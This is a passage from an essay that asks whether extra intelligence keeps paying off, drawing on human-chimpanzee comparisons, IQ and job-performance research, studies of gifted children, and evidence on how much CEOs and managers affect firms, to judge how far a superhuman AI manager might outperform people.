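If individual humans and chimpanzees differ only modestly on such tests, the difference in power must come largely from something else. Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, attributes it to language that can express complex ideas and to technology that each generation improves, neither of which chimpanzees have. Vinding argues that going from no physics to physics, or from no theory of evolution to one, can happen only once. An AI could refine what people know, but refinements are smaller steps than the original discoveries.

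The timing supports Vinding. Our species is roughly 200,000 years old, but farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. People therefore had modern brains, or nearly so, for more than nine-tenths of their history before their power over the world grew so much. A reader's comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises related evidence from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. European explorers died because they lacked knowledge that local hunter-gatherers had, and some small, isolated groups forgot how to make boats. Another reader objects that even early hunter-gatherers had far more sophisticated technology than any ape. That is fair, but most of the growth in human power still happened in the last few thousand years.

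Culture can't fully explain the difference, because chimpanzees who live among people don't acquire it. A chimpanzee put in charge of the failing firm, with the same accounts and staff, would achieve nothing. Yudkowsky imagines a device that copies skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, and thinks chimpanzees with this device would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. But this reply only partly restores the analogy, because the chimpanzee fails by being unable to use the accounts at all. A human manager can use them, so a machine can't gain its lead over the manager in the same way.

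An AI might still gain a large advantage over people by using culture much better than they do. Yudkowsky suggests that people may be only 1% of the way past the threshold of sharing knowledge, since they can't copy a complete skill from one head to another or duplicate an Einstein. He acknowledges that the first 1% may bring most of the benefit, but asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech did if the decisive step was already in the past. The example gives his view some support, but the Industrial Revolution came about three centuries after the press, and printing was only one of its causes.

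The psychology of copying gives another reason to think that improvements can keep bringing benefits. Suppose each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly from the last one. On average, the tenth learner is the first to get it wrong. At 95% it is the 20th learner, and at 99% the 100th, so each reduction in errors adds more learners than the one before. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites experiments by Lewis and Laland that suggest a similar pattern. However, books already preserve a great deal of knowledge without error. People are now more often limited by the 20 to 30 years it takes to train an expert, a delay that a machine able to copy its own skills would avoid.

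Nobody has worked out how much of humans' advantage over chimpanzees comes from better brains and how much from culture. Suppose humans are a million times as powerful as chimpanzees by some measure. If culture accounts for a factor of 100,000, better brains account for a factor of ten. If culture accounts for a factor of only 100, brains account for 10,000. A machine that repeated only the brain's part of the gain would be ten times as powerful as people in the first case and 10,000 times as powerful in the second. This calculation is too simple, because brains and culture each helped the other develop. Cooking, for example, is a cultural skill that allowed smaller stomachs and larger brains, which then made more culture possible.

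### Could people already understand anything?

The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. If so, no mind could surpass us in the way we surpass chimpanzees. *Are Human Brains Universal?* argues along similar lines. People can fly and launch rockets, which chimpanzees never will, but it is hard to name anything equally useful that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation could never do before the end of the universe. On this view, a machine with a larger memory and many simultaneous trains of thought would reach the same results sooner.

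The idea resembles the computer science result that a simple computer with unlimited memory and time can run any program that a more powerful one can. Yudkowsky replies that this kind of universality is too easy to achieve to matter. Someone who can't grasp linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape. The tape would then contain an understanding of linear algebra that the person still lacked. An immortal mouse could be universal in the same sense. Yudkowsky concedes that all the future technologies we can imagine seem to be within human understanding, but we could hardly have imagined any that weren't.

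The phrase "in principle" also leaves out most of what matters in practice, including how long a solution takes. The post on universality accepts that an AI might solve in a reasonable time what would take human scientists centuries. If people need 300 years to solve a problem and a machine needs one, the machine is 300 times faster, even if both would eventually solve it. A manager whose firm will run out of money in the spring has to find a solution before then, so being able to find one eventually is not enough.

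Vinding's essay also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who observes that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have whole sciences of how minds work. This is a good reason to doubt that a superior machine would be completely incomprehensible to people, but they might still be unable to keep up with it. Similarly, anyone who has learned the rules of chess can understand what a grandmaster is trying to do but will still lose to one.

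### Would a similar gap open suddenly?

Some writers use the chimpanzee comparison to argue that AI will pull ahead abruptly. Farming began within the last 12,000 years, or 0.2% of the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. That is sudden for evolution, but it would be a very long time in engineering.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered another reason for caution in a 2018 argument that Ngo quotes. Evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving more offspring, not for science or technology, and an individual gains little by passing knowledge on, even if the group gains enormously. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at accumulating culture could therefore go unused for millions of years, then have a dramatic effect once they evolved. AI developers try to make each system more useful than the last, so they should find such gains along the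 way and progress should be smoother. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, likewise attributes the human leap to circumstances peculiar to evolution. One may be that our ancestors had to create culture while they were evolving the ability to learn it. Language models have a vast written culture available from the start.

Ngo isn't convinced that evolution merely overlooked something, because culture may be of little use to an animal until its memory and social skills are good enough to copy reliably. If so, even a breeder who selected for culture would see little benefit at first and a great deal later. Ngo's very rough estimates of the chance that each explanation is the main one were 40% for this one, 45% for Christiano's, and 15% for cultural skills being too complex for apes to acquire.

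Developers can overlook things too. Ngo gives the example of AI researchers dismissing neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave the details of a modern network to an automatic training process, which may optimise for whatever is easiest to measure and miss a valuable skill for the same reason that evolution did. Yudkowsky remarks that people program computers with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. This supports Ngo's side, because it shows that an ability selected for a few tasks can cover many others.

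The dispute is about how fast AI will improve, and Christiano's argument does not imply a smaller eventual gap. If evolution produced scientists without selecting for scientific ability, people who do aim for that ability might get further. Ngo notes that even Christiano's gradual version of AI progress is much faster than in any mainstream view.

### One case, or perhaps two

More intelligent animals don't generally dominate less intelligent ones. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than the leopards they live alongside, yet leopards quite often kill them. Chimpanzees also don't reshape the forest to suit themselves. Human dominance therefore seems to result from crossing some threshold, and we know of only one species that has crossed it.

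The closest parallel to the difference between humans and chimpanzees is the difference between apes and monkeys. The two groups split between 24 and 29 million years ago, and apes evolved larger brains for their size. This made little difference on the tests that Schmitt and colleagues used, and apes have nothing like the power over monkeys that humans have. The tests may be too crude to detect the larger brain's benefits. Still, if larger brains led to space travel in humans but only slightly better use of sticks in apes, more brainpower doesn't reliably bring a proportionate increase in what a species can do.

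The difference between humans and chimpanzees shows that one species can far surpass another in ability, and there is no good reason to think that humans are the last species or system that could open such a gap. Yudkowsky lists abilities that people lack and a machine might have, such as rewriting its own program, expanding onto new hardware or carrying out billions of steps in sequence without a mistake. He finds it very hard to believe that so young a species has already crossed every important threshold. His judgement that more thresholds exist is reasonable, but it includes no estimate of how far above people the next one lies, or of how much a machine would gain by crossing it when people already have language, writing and science.

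## Do the most able people keep gaining from extra ability?

Humans and chimpanzees differ in both brains and culture, so comparing them can't show how much a better brain helps by itself. People living in the same country at the same time share a language, schools and technology, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of ability. If extra ability helped the most able people only a little, that would be a reason to doubt that a much more able machine would achieve much more than they do.

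### Test scores and job performance

Researchers usually express the link between test scores and job performance as a correlation. A correlation of 0 means scores don't help to predict performance, and a correlation of 1 means they predict it perfectly. In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised earlier research and put the correlation for general mental ability at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put it at 0.31 in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people, and reports a correlation of 0.22.

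Much of the gap between 0.51 and 0.31 comes from a correction. Researchers can compare scores with performance only among people who got the job. If the firm hired the highest-scoring applicants, its employees' scores differ little and so predict performance poorly. Researchers therefore raise the observed correlation to estimate what it would be among all applicants.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that earlier summaries raised the correlation between test scores and job performance too far. When a firm hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation (SD) of scores among its employees is only 60% of the SD among applicants, so the correlation needs a large correction. When the firm uses another method, such as an interview, the SD among employees is usually at least 90% of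 the SD among applicants, because other methods correlate only moderately with the test. In about 80% of the studies, researchers tested existing employees, whose employers had almost never used that test to choose them. Earlier summaries applied the large correction to these studies too.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that the spread of scores in these studies really was narrow. Most of the evidence on ability tests comes from the US Employment Service, whose manual gives the standard deviation (SD) for each group of workers. Hunter had calculated that this was about two-thirds of the SD in the whole workforce. Hiring may have narrowed the spread, but so may dismissing people who do badly and promoting people who do well. Ones and Viswesvaran prefer corrections that raise the correlation from 0.32 to 0.74 in professional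 and managerial jobs, and from 0.13 to 0.39 in unskilled jobs.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An employer wants to know how well a test separates the applicants for one job. A comparison of the most able person with the least able covers everyone, so the whole workforce is the better standard for it. But when a correction more than doubles the observed figure, the result depends more on the correction than on the observations. Bobko, Roth and colleagues still dispute the lower estimates, calling them "flawed and misleading" in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (2025). Even without correction, the correlation is more than twice as high in professional and managerial jobs as in unskilled ones, which suggests ability matters more in complex work.

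Performance is also hard to measure. Most of these studies use supervisors' ratings, which can depend on office politics or on how much of the work the supervisor sees. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes reanalysed older data in which test scores correlated 0.49 with results on hands-on tests of the job, but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Sackett's group objects that hands-on tests measure people's best work, which may differ from their work on an ordinary day.

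For two people who differ by one SD in ability, such as managers with IQs of 115 and 130, the correlation equals the abler one's expected lead in performance, in SDs. The table shows what each estimate implies if ability and performance both follow bell curves. The last column uses the earlier finding by Hunter and colleagues that the SD of output in the most complex jobs is 48% of average output.

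| Estimate | Correlation | Chance that the abler person performs better | Abler person's expected lead in output, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 56% | 11% |
| Revised estimate from older studies | 0.31 | 59% | 15% |
| Schmidt and Hunter's estimate | 0.51 | 66% | 24% |
| Professional and managerial jobs, with the largest correction | 0.74 | 78% | 36% |

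At a correlation of 0.31, the lower-scoring of two managers does better about four times in ten. Test scores therefore explain only a small part of the difference between a manager who ruins a firm and one who rescues it. Ability in the broader sense may explain more, because an IQ test is only a rough measure of the ability to run a firm.

### Is there a point where extra ability stops helping?

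A single correlation across all ability levels could hide a levelling-off near the top. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to test the popular belief that extra ability is useless or even harmful above an IQ of 100 or 120. People who scored higher in youth did better in most areas of later life, including education, work and health. For most outcomes, the relation was either close to a straight line or almost absent, and nearly all departures from a straight line were too small to matter.

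This is good evidence against a threshold at 120, but it covers few people with extremely high scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a sample of that size would contain about 66 people more than three SDs above the average, and one or two people more than four SDs above it.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, concentrates on the top of the ability range. Stanley's team gave the SAT to children of about 12 or 13 who were far ahead of their classmates. The SAT is meant for university applicants about four years older, so it was hard enough to tell very able children apart. In 2008, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 participants from the top 1%, more than 25 years after they took the test. Those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, even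 among people whose highest degrees were at the same level. Other reports from the study found that higher scorers within the top 1% were also more likely to earn doctorates.

These results suggest that differences in ability still matter within the top 1%, along with effort and luck. Finnish data also support this. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. But the share of people with at least one patent doesn't show how much more the ablest achieved. High scores may also have brought children better teaching and more encouragement, which would have helped them later.

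### The Terman study

People often cite Lewis Terman's study of gifted children as evidence that very high ability adds little. In 1921, Terman, a psychologist, began to follow about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had IQs of at least 135. As adults, they were much more likely than other Americans to have degrees and professional careers. However, few became famous, and the most successful men in the group had had only slightly higher IQs as children than the least successful. None of the participants won a Nobel Prize, but two boys who had scored too low to enter the study, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, later did.

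The lack of Nobel Prizes among Terman's participants proves little. If one person in a million wins one and every winner comes from the top 1% of ability, then one in 10,000 of that top 1% wins, and a group of 1,500 would have 0.15 winners on average. The small difference in childhood IQ between the most and least successful men is better evidence that things other than IQ mattered a great deal. But Terman's tests were worse than Stanley's at distinguishing between very able children, and his participants began their careers during the Depression and the Second World War. Many of the women had little chance of a career. Terman also helped some participants with recommendations, so their success was not due to ability alone.

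*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models an economy in which extra intelligence brings less and less unless physical resources grow too. It cites Terman's study as showing that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. But IQ has no true zero, so it isn't clear what proportionate success would be.

### Are the highest earners the most able?

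Kording and Marinescu also cite *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), which compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory test for military service. Over most of the wage range, men with higher wages had higher average scores. Above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in wages. Linköping University (2023) reports a similar result for prestige. Among accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament, differences in job prestige were unrelated to ability.

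Finland and Norway don't show this plateau. In Terviö's Finnish data, average scores rise faster towards the top of the earnings range, and 29% of the top 1% of earners received the highest of the test's nine grades. In Sweden, the share with the highest grade falls steeply among the top 3% of earners. A later study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, reported in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), covered more than 350,000 men in Finland and more than 350,000 in Norway. In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and ability rose most steeply at the top.

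Terviö could not explain why Sweden differs. This may be because the countries distinguish wages from capital income differently. Bastani and Waldenström (2022), in *The Ability Gradient in Tax Responsiveness*, found that high-ability business owners in Sweden shift income in response to taxes, so a study of wages might miss some of the ablest high earners. In Finland, though, leaving out business income made little difference. Until someone explains the Swedish result, it is weak evidence about high earners in general.

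### How a plateau in earnings can coexist with gains from ability

Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't show that extra ability stops bringing benefits. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able the highest earners are, not how much the most able people earn. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 are exceptionally able and have a one-in-five chance of a top income, while the other 990 have a one-in-fifty chance. About 20 of the 22 top earners will not be exceptionally able, even though exceptional ability makes a top income ten times as likely.

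Luck can flatten the curve or even turn it downwards. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes Denrell and Liu's mathematical model of cumulative advantage. In the model, most of the greatest successes go to moderately able people who had a lucky start, because they far outnumber exceptionally able people. Family money and connections could have a similar effect, and Keuschnigg and colleagues expected luck and family background to matter most at the top.

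Income also differs from output. Among the researchers Shockley studied, the most productive exceeded their colleagues far more in papers than in pay. A brilliant physicist who stays at a university instead of joining a bank lowers the average ability of top earners without necessarily achieving less. Much of a discovery's value goes to other people, so it doesn't appear in the discoverer's wages.

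The Swedish test also couldn't distinguish the most able man in a thousand from the most able in a hundred. It had nine grades, and about 15% of the men were in the top two, according to Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023). But Terviö found nearly the same curve in Finland using more precise scores, so the coarse grades probably weren't the only cause of the plateau.

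A top income usually requires several strengths, so top earners tend to be less exceptional in each one than in the combination. Suppose that wages depend equally on seven independent traits, such as ability, drive and social skill. The top 1% of earners would average about 2.7 SDs above the mean on the seven combined, but only about one SD above it on each. That matches the modest scores of Sweden's top earners. It doesn't explain why the curve is flat, because under these assumptions average ability would keep rising with income all the way to the highest earner.

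### Extending the curve beyond the human range

All these studies cover people within a few SDs of the average, where very different curves can fit the data almost equally well. The table starts from the estimate that one SD of ability adds 15% to average output in a complex job, and compares three ways to continue the curve from there. The last row is 14.25 SDs above the average, where the AI Futures Project's rule puts a superintelligence if the best human is at 4.75 SDs.

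| Ability, in SDs above average | Each SD adds 15% of average output | Each SD multiplies output by 1.15 | Each SD adds 15%, but gains stop at 3 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| 14.25 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 1.45 |

At three SDs, the highest and lowest results differ by about 5%, far too little to detect among the few people at that level. At 14.25 SDs, the highest result is five times the lowest. Extending either a straight line or a plateau to a superintelligent machine is therefore guesswork.

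Even 7.3 is not an upper limit, because the 15% comes from human workers, who all need sleep and can be in only one place at a time. It leaves out any gain from running a thousand copies of the same manager. Equal steps in SDs also may not be equal steps in ability, so the step from 13 to 14 SDs could be worth more or less than the step from 1 to 2.

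## How much does the ability of the person in charge change an organisation?

The comparison between two managers of the same firm depends on the assumptions that the person in charge makes a large difference and that ability is the reason. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman challenged the second assumption in 2022. They expect AI's main advantage over people to be processing large amounts of information quickly, which IQ scores roughly measure in humans. They argue that if this skill decided who leads well, the leaders of companies and countries would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three SDs above the average, but they don't. In the Swedish figures they cite, doctors score higher than mayors, members of parliament and the chief executives (CEOs) of large companies, although the CEOs earn about three times as much as the doctors.

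Barak and Edelman infer that an AI engineer may far outperform a human engineer, while an AI CEO would have a much smaller advantage over a human CEO, if any. They also argue that the distant future is too unpredictable for extra ability to help much. They assume the human CEO has AI engineers and advisers, so an AI CEO would have to be better at choosing the firm's direction, not only at analysis.

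### The test scores of Swedish chief executives

The most detailed evidence on leaders' scores comes from the Swedish army test, taken at about 18, that was also used in the study of top earners. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the results of 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 of the men ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The army graded reasoning on a scale from 1 to 9. Psychologists also interviewed each man and graded his personality on the same scale, giving higher marks for persistence, initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

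| Group | Number of men | Average reasoning score | SDs above all men | Average personality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,268,176 | 5.15 | 0 | 5.09 |
| CEOs, firm's assets below $13 million | 21,937 | 6.02 | 0.45 | 6.14 |
| CEOs, $13 million to $130 million | 3,266 | 6.60 | 0.75 | 6.67 |
| CEOs, $130 million to $1.3 billion | 672 | 6.84 | 0.88 | 6.93 |
| CEOs, above $1.3 billion | 148 | 7.16 | 1.04 | 7.36 |
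| Engineers | 39,567 | 7.11 | 1.02 | 5.89 |
| Physicians | 9,384 | 7.49 | 1.21 | 6.37 |

Barak and Edelman are right about the scores. The median CEO of a large firm scored higher in reasoning than 83% of men. Only 17% of these CEOs received the highest grade, which went to the top 4% of men, so at most 17% of them could be in the top 0.1%.

The usual reply is that CEOs, like top earners, need several strengths and so rarely stand out as much in any one. The Swedish figures support this. When Adams and colleagues combined reasoning, personality and height according to how well each predicted becoming a CEO, personality got 58% of the weight, reasoning 31% and height 12%. The median CEO of a large firm scored higher than 95% of men on this measure, but more than 60,000 men scored higher still, and about 18,000 of them worked in company management. Something else, such as experience, connections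 or luck, must have decided who reached the top.

We can infer little about the value of intelligence from the CEOs' average reasoning score. The 148 CEOs of large firms make up about one in 8,600 of the men. If they were exactly the 148 men best suited to the job, and suitability followed a bell curve, they would average 3.9 SDs above the mean in suitability. If reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.27 with suitability, they would average only about one SD above the mean in reasoning, as the real CEOs do. Recent estimates of the correlation between test scores and job performance run from 0.22 to 0.31, so the CEOs' scores are about what we would expect if intelligence helped a CEO as much as it helps other workers.

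The chance of becoming a CEO also rises steeply with the score. Men with the highest reasoning grade were about 40 times as likely to run a large firm as men in roughly the lower half of the range. Most men with the highest grade still never ran one, because there are few of these jobs.

But intelligence could help people win the job without making them better at it. CEO pay is some evidence that boards value intelligence. Among CEOs with similar personality scores and heights, one standard deviation of reasoning ability went with about 13% higher pay, or 7% when their firms were also of similar size. Adams and colleagues divided the highest grade into four groups, each containing about 1% of all men, and the relation was still close to a straight line. This is further evidence that extra ability doesn't stop helping above some threshold, even though the average score of Sweden's top earners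 levels off.

Profits don't show the same pattern. Among executives who had worked at more than one firm, a reasoning score one standard deviation higher was associated with a return on assets about 0.8 percentage points lower. Adams and colleagues suggest that struggling firms may look for abler CEOs, which would make ability appear harmful. The result is also only just statistically significant. Barak and Edelman consider whether firms would do better with cleverer CEOs but fail to hire them, and find this implausible given how much firms pay their CEOs. Their reasoning is sensible if boards can recognise a good CEO in advance, which may be difficult.

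### Separating the leader from the firm

A successful firm can attract a good CEO, and a good CEO can make a firm successful, so comparing firms doesn't show which came first. In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 executives who had worked at more than one large American firm. Their method divides each year's result into four parts:

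result = firm's usual level + effect of the year + effect of the executive + everything else

One way to measure an executive's effect is to see whether profits rise above a firm's usual level when the executive arrives, and do so again at the executive's next firm. With this method, differences between executives explained about five percentage points of the variation in return on assets beyond what other factors explained. Executives also seemed to carry habits from one firm to the next, such as a taste for acquisitions or debt.

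Executives don't move between firms at random, which makes their effect hard to isolate. A board that has already decided to cut costs may hire someone known for cutting costs, and the firm might have made the same cuts under anyone. In 2013, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce found unusually large changes in policy after boards forced CEOs out, but not after CEOs left for reasons outside the board's control, such as death or illness. This suggests that some of the apparent effect of executives comes from the board's decision to change course.

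Chance can also look like skill. Suppose that a firm's profits vary entirely at random and that three CEOs each run it for five years. One will have better years than the others by luck. In a simple analysis, differences between the CEOs would appear to explain about 14% of the variation in profits, on average, although none of them had any effect. If each stayed for ten years, good and bad luck would have more time to cancel out, and the figure would fall to about 7%.

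The management researcher Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of the "CEO effect" in earlier studies was due to chance. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that he had overstated the role of chance. They used a statistical model that gives less weight to a CEO's record when it covers only a few years, and still found an effect much larger than luck would produce. Fitza was not persuaded. A manager who looks brilliant may only have had a few lucky years, in which case the gap between the best and worst records exaggerates the gap in ability.

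Illness provides a better test, because it removes a CEO for reasons that usually have nothing to do with the firm. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used hospital stays to compare firms with and without their usual CEO. The sample covered nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms between 1996 and 2012, according to INSEAD, where Bennedsen worked. *Do CEOs Matter?* reports that a ten-day stay by the CEO lowered operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. The losses were larger in growing firms, in family firms and in industries that depend heavily on skilled staff.

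Even a short stay often led to a long absence from work, which may explain how ten days, only 2.7% of a year, reduced a year's profitability by 5.8%. The study is good evidence that CEOs matter, and it avoids the problem of who hires whom. However, it compares having a CEO with partly lacking one. A firm could suffer badly when its CEO is away and still do equally well under any of a hundred competent replacements.

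### Moving managers between teams

To measure how much managers differ in ability, researchers need to compare several doing the same work. Alessandra Fenizia came close to this in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (2022), which followed managers as they rotated between offices of Italy's social security agency. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised an office's productivity by about 10%. Much of the gain came because older workers retired when a more productive manager took over, leaving fewer people to do the same work.

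Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, went further and assigned managers to teams at random. They brought 555 people to a laboratory at the University of Essex and formed 728 teams, each with one manager and two workers. Each manager led up to four teams. The teams had eight minutes, including two short breaks, to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. A team's score was its result on the type of problem it did worst, so doing well on two types could not make up for neglecting the third. Managers decided who worked on what, and had to ask the workers how each part was going.

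A manager one standard deviation (SD) better than average raised the team's score by 0.28 SDs. Improving the problem-solving skills of the two workers by one SD raised it by 0.27 SDs, so the manager mattered about as much as both workers combined. Part of the manager's contribution came from solving problems personally. After Weidmann and colleagues allowed for everyone's problem-solving skills, the effect of a better manager was 0.22 SDs. Chance alone would produce an effect this large about three times in a hundred.

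With an effect of 0.28 SDs, a team whose manager is two SDs above average would score 1.1 SDs higher than one whose manager is two SDs below. But differences between managers account for only about 8% of the variation in team scores (0.28²). The rest comes from the workers, the particular problems and luck, so a few results are weak evidence of who manages well.

Half of the managers in the experiment were chosen by lottery, so it could test what predicts success among people who weren't selected for looking like leaders. Only two of the measured traits clearly predicted success: fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (correlation 0.22), and skill at allocating limited resources in a separate economic game (0.23). Age, sex, work experience and an outgoing personality made no clear difference. People who most wanted to be in charge did slightly worse than those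 chosen by lottery, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

The two correlations probably understate how much these skills matter, because four short rounds are a poor measure of anyone's ability to manage. A rough correction for this raises a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.5. Only 90 managers were chosen by lottery, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Still, the experiment is some evidence that intelligence matters to leadership, at least when the task is dividing up intellectual work.

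The same researchers then studied managers who moved between the stores of a South American grocery chain. A manager one SD better than average raised a store's annual sales by about 25%, or $4.1 million. Skill in the economic game again predicted performance, but managers one SD better at the game were only 0.19 SDs better at running a store. The chain didn't assign managers at random, so the 25% is less reliable than the laboratory result. In other organisations, including the public offices Fenizia studied, similar studies estimated the gain from a manager one SD better at 10% to 22%.

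An organisation can also improve without a change of manager. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues sent consultants to a random selection of large textile firms near Mumbai to teach ordinary routines, such as recording defects, tracking stock and servicing machines before they broke. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, compared with similar factories that received only a short assessment.

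This gain is about as large as the gain from a manager who is one standard deviation better, but it came from knowledge that good firms elsewhere already had. An AI could spread that knowledge cheaply to firms that lack it. The Indian factories show how much a badly run firm can gain by reaching ordinary good practice, not how much the best-run firm could gain by going beyond it.

### Why tiny gaps in talent can justify large gaps in pay

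A well-known estimate suggests that the best CEOs differ very little. Gabaix and Landier's *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* estimates from CEO pay at American firms that replacing the 250th most talented CEO with the most talented would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%, even though the most talented CEO earns over 500% more.

Their model assumes that a CEO's contribution grows in proportion to the firm:

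increase in the firm's value = C × T × S

Here S is the size of the firm, T is the CEO's talent, and C converts talent into a percentage gain. An improvement of 0.016% is worth $4 million to a firm worth $25 billion, and $80 million to one worth $500 billion. The largest firm can therefore offer the most for the best CEO. In the model the best CEO ends up at the largest firm, the second best at the second largest, and so on. At each rank, the firm pays just enough extra for a slightly better CEO to match the extra value that person brings. If w is pay and n is the CEO's rank, then

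change in w from one rank to the next = C × S(n) × change in T

Firm sizes and pay are public, so this equation gives the differences in talent. Large firms roughly follow a rule under which the 10th largest is a tenth the size of the largest, and pay rises with the cube root of firm size, so a firm eight times as large pays twice as much. Gabaix and Landier add a result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the highest values in a large group, which gives the general form of the gaps near the top. In 2004, a firm ranked about 250th was worth $25 billion and paid its CEO about $8.3 million. Together these give

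gain from replacing CEO number n with number 1 = 0.0000042 × (n^(2/3) − 1)

For n = 250, n^(2/3) is about 39.7 and the gain is 0.00016, or 0.016%. Pay differs far more because it depends on the firm's size as well as the CEO's talent. Under the cube-root rule, the top CEO earns 6.3 times as much as the 250th (6.3 is the cube root of 250).

The estimate seems to be strong evidence against large gains from a superhuman CEO. The formula implies an upper limit on talent, reached when n is zero. A CEO at this limit would add only 0.0004% more to a firm's value than the current best, or about $2 million at a firm worth $500 billion. If that were the most any mind could add, replacing the best human CEO with a machine would hardly be worthwhile.

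But the limit applies to people drawn from the same population as today's CEOs. The top 250 have come through a long selection from many thousands of candidates, so we should expect them to be alike. The fastest sprinter in the world is only slightly faster than the 250th fastest, yet a motorcycle is much faster than either. In the same way, we can't infer from the small differences between top CEOs how far an artificial intelligence could surpass them.

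The estimate also counts only the talent that boards can recognise in advance. Gabaix and Landier use "talent" to mean expected talent, given a manager's record and characteristics. Suppose half of all candidates would raise a firm's value by 10%, the other half would lower it by 10%, and no board could tell them apart. All the candidates would earn the same, and the model would show no gap in talent, although the true gap would be 20% of the firm's value. This may partly explain why the gaps estimated from pay are hundredths of a percent, while studies of managers' results find gains of 10% or more. The studies also compare different groups, since shop managers have passed through much less selection than the CEOs of the 250 largest firms.

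Share prices sometimes suggest that a CEO is worth far more than 0.016%. Marginal Revolution's *Why Top CEOs Earn Big Paychecks* (2024) notes that the restaurant chain Chipotle lost about $5.5 billion in value, roughly 7%, in a day when its CEO, Brian Niccol, left for Starbucks in August 2024. Investors may have taken his departure as a sign of trouble ahead, and he knew the business better than any newcomer would. This is also a single striking case, and thousands of other departures have moved share prices less. Still, investors evidently didn't believe that Chipotle could replace him with an almost identical CEO.

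Later evidence supports the link between pay and firm size but is less informative about talent. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, reports that firm values fell by 17% and CEO pay by 28% between 2007 and 2009, then rose by 19% and 22% over the next two years. But if large firms pay more because they compete for talent, the link between size and pay should be weaker in industries where a CEO's skills are hard to transfer to another firm. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* finds very little evidence of this and concludes that firm size may stand for something other than talent. If CEOs of large firms earn more only because they are in a better position to raise their own pay, the figure of 0.016% doesn't measure talent.

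The formula does give one reason to expect a large benefit from a machine only slightly better than people. A human CEO can run only one large firm at a time, so a small advantage applies to only one firm's S. If copies of a machine ran 100 firms, each worth $25 billion, an advantage of 0.016% would be worth $400 million instead of $4 million. The machine would be very valuable, but each firm would be worth only 0.016% more.

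### From human leaders to an artificial one

All the leaders in these studies had human brains and about the same number of waking hours, and they saw only a small part of what happened in their organisations. They could also ask people who reasoned better than they did, such as a firm's engineers, which helps to explain why firms don't need a CEO from the top 0.1%. A human CEO could benefit from an AI adviser in the same way, as Barak and Edelman expect, but would still have to understand the advice and choose between competing proposals in limited time. A machine that could read every report and question every employee would differ from human leaders in ways that they don't differ from each other.

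In the laboratory teams, Weidmann and colleagues found that good managers helped mainly by noticing which work had fallen behind and by keeping people motivated. Managers one standard deviation above average made about half as many monitoring errors as the others. A machine could improve on their monitoring only by eliminating the errors that remained. To gain more, it would have to do something the human managers didn't, such as redesigning the work, and the rules of the experiment left little room for that.

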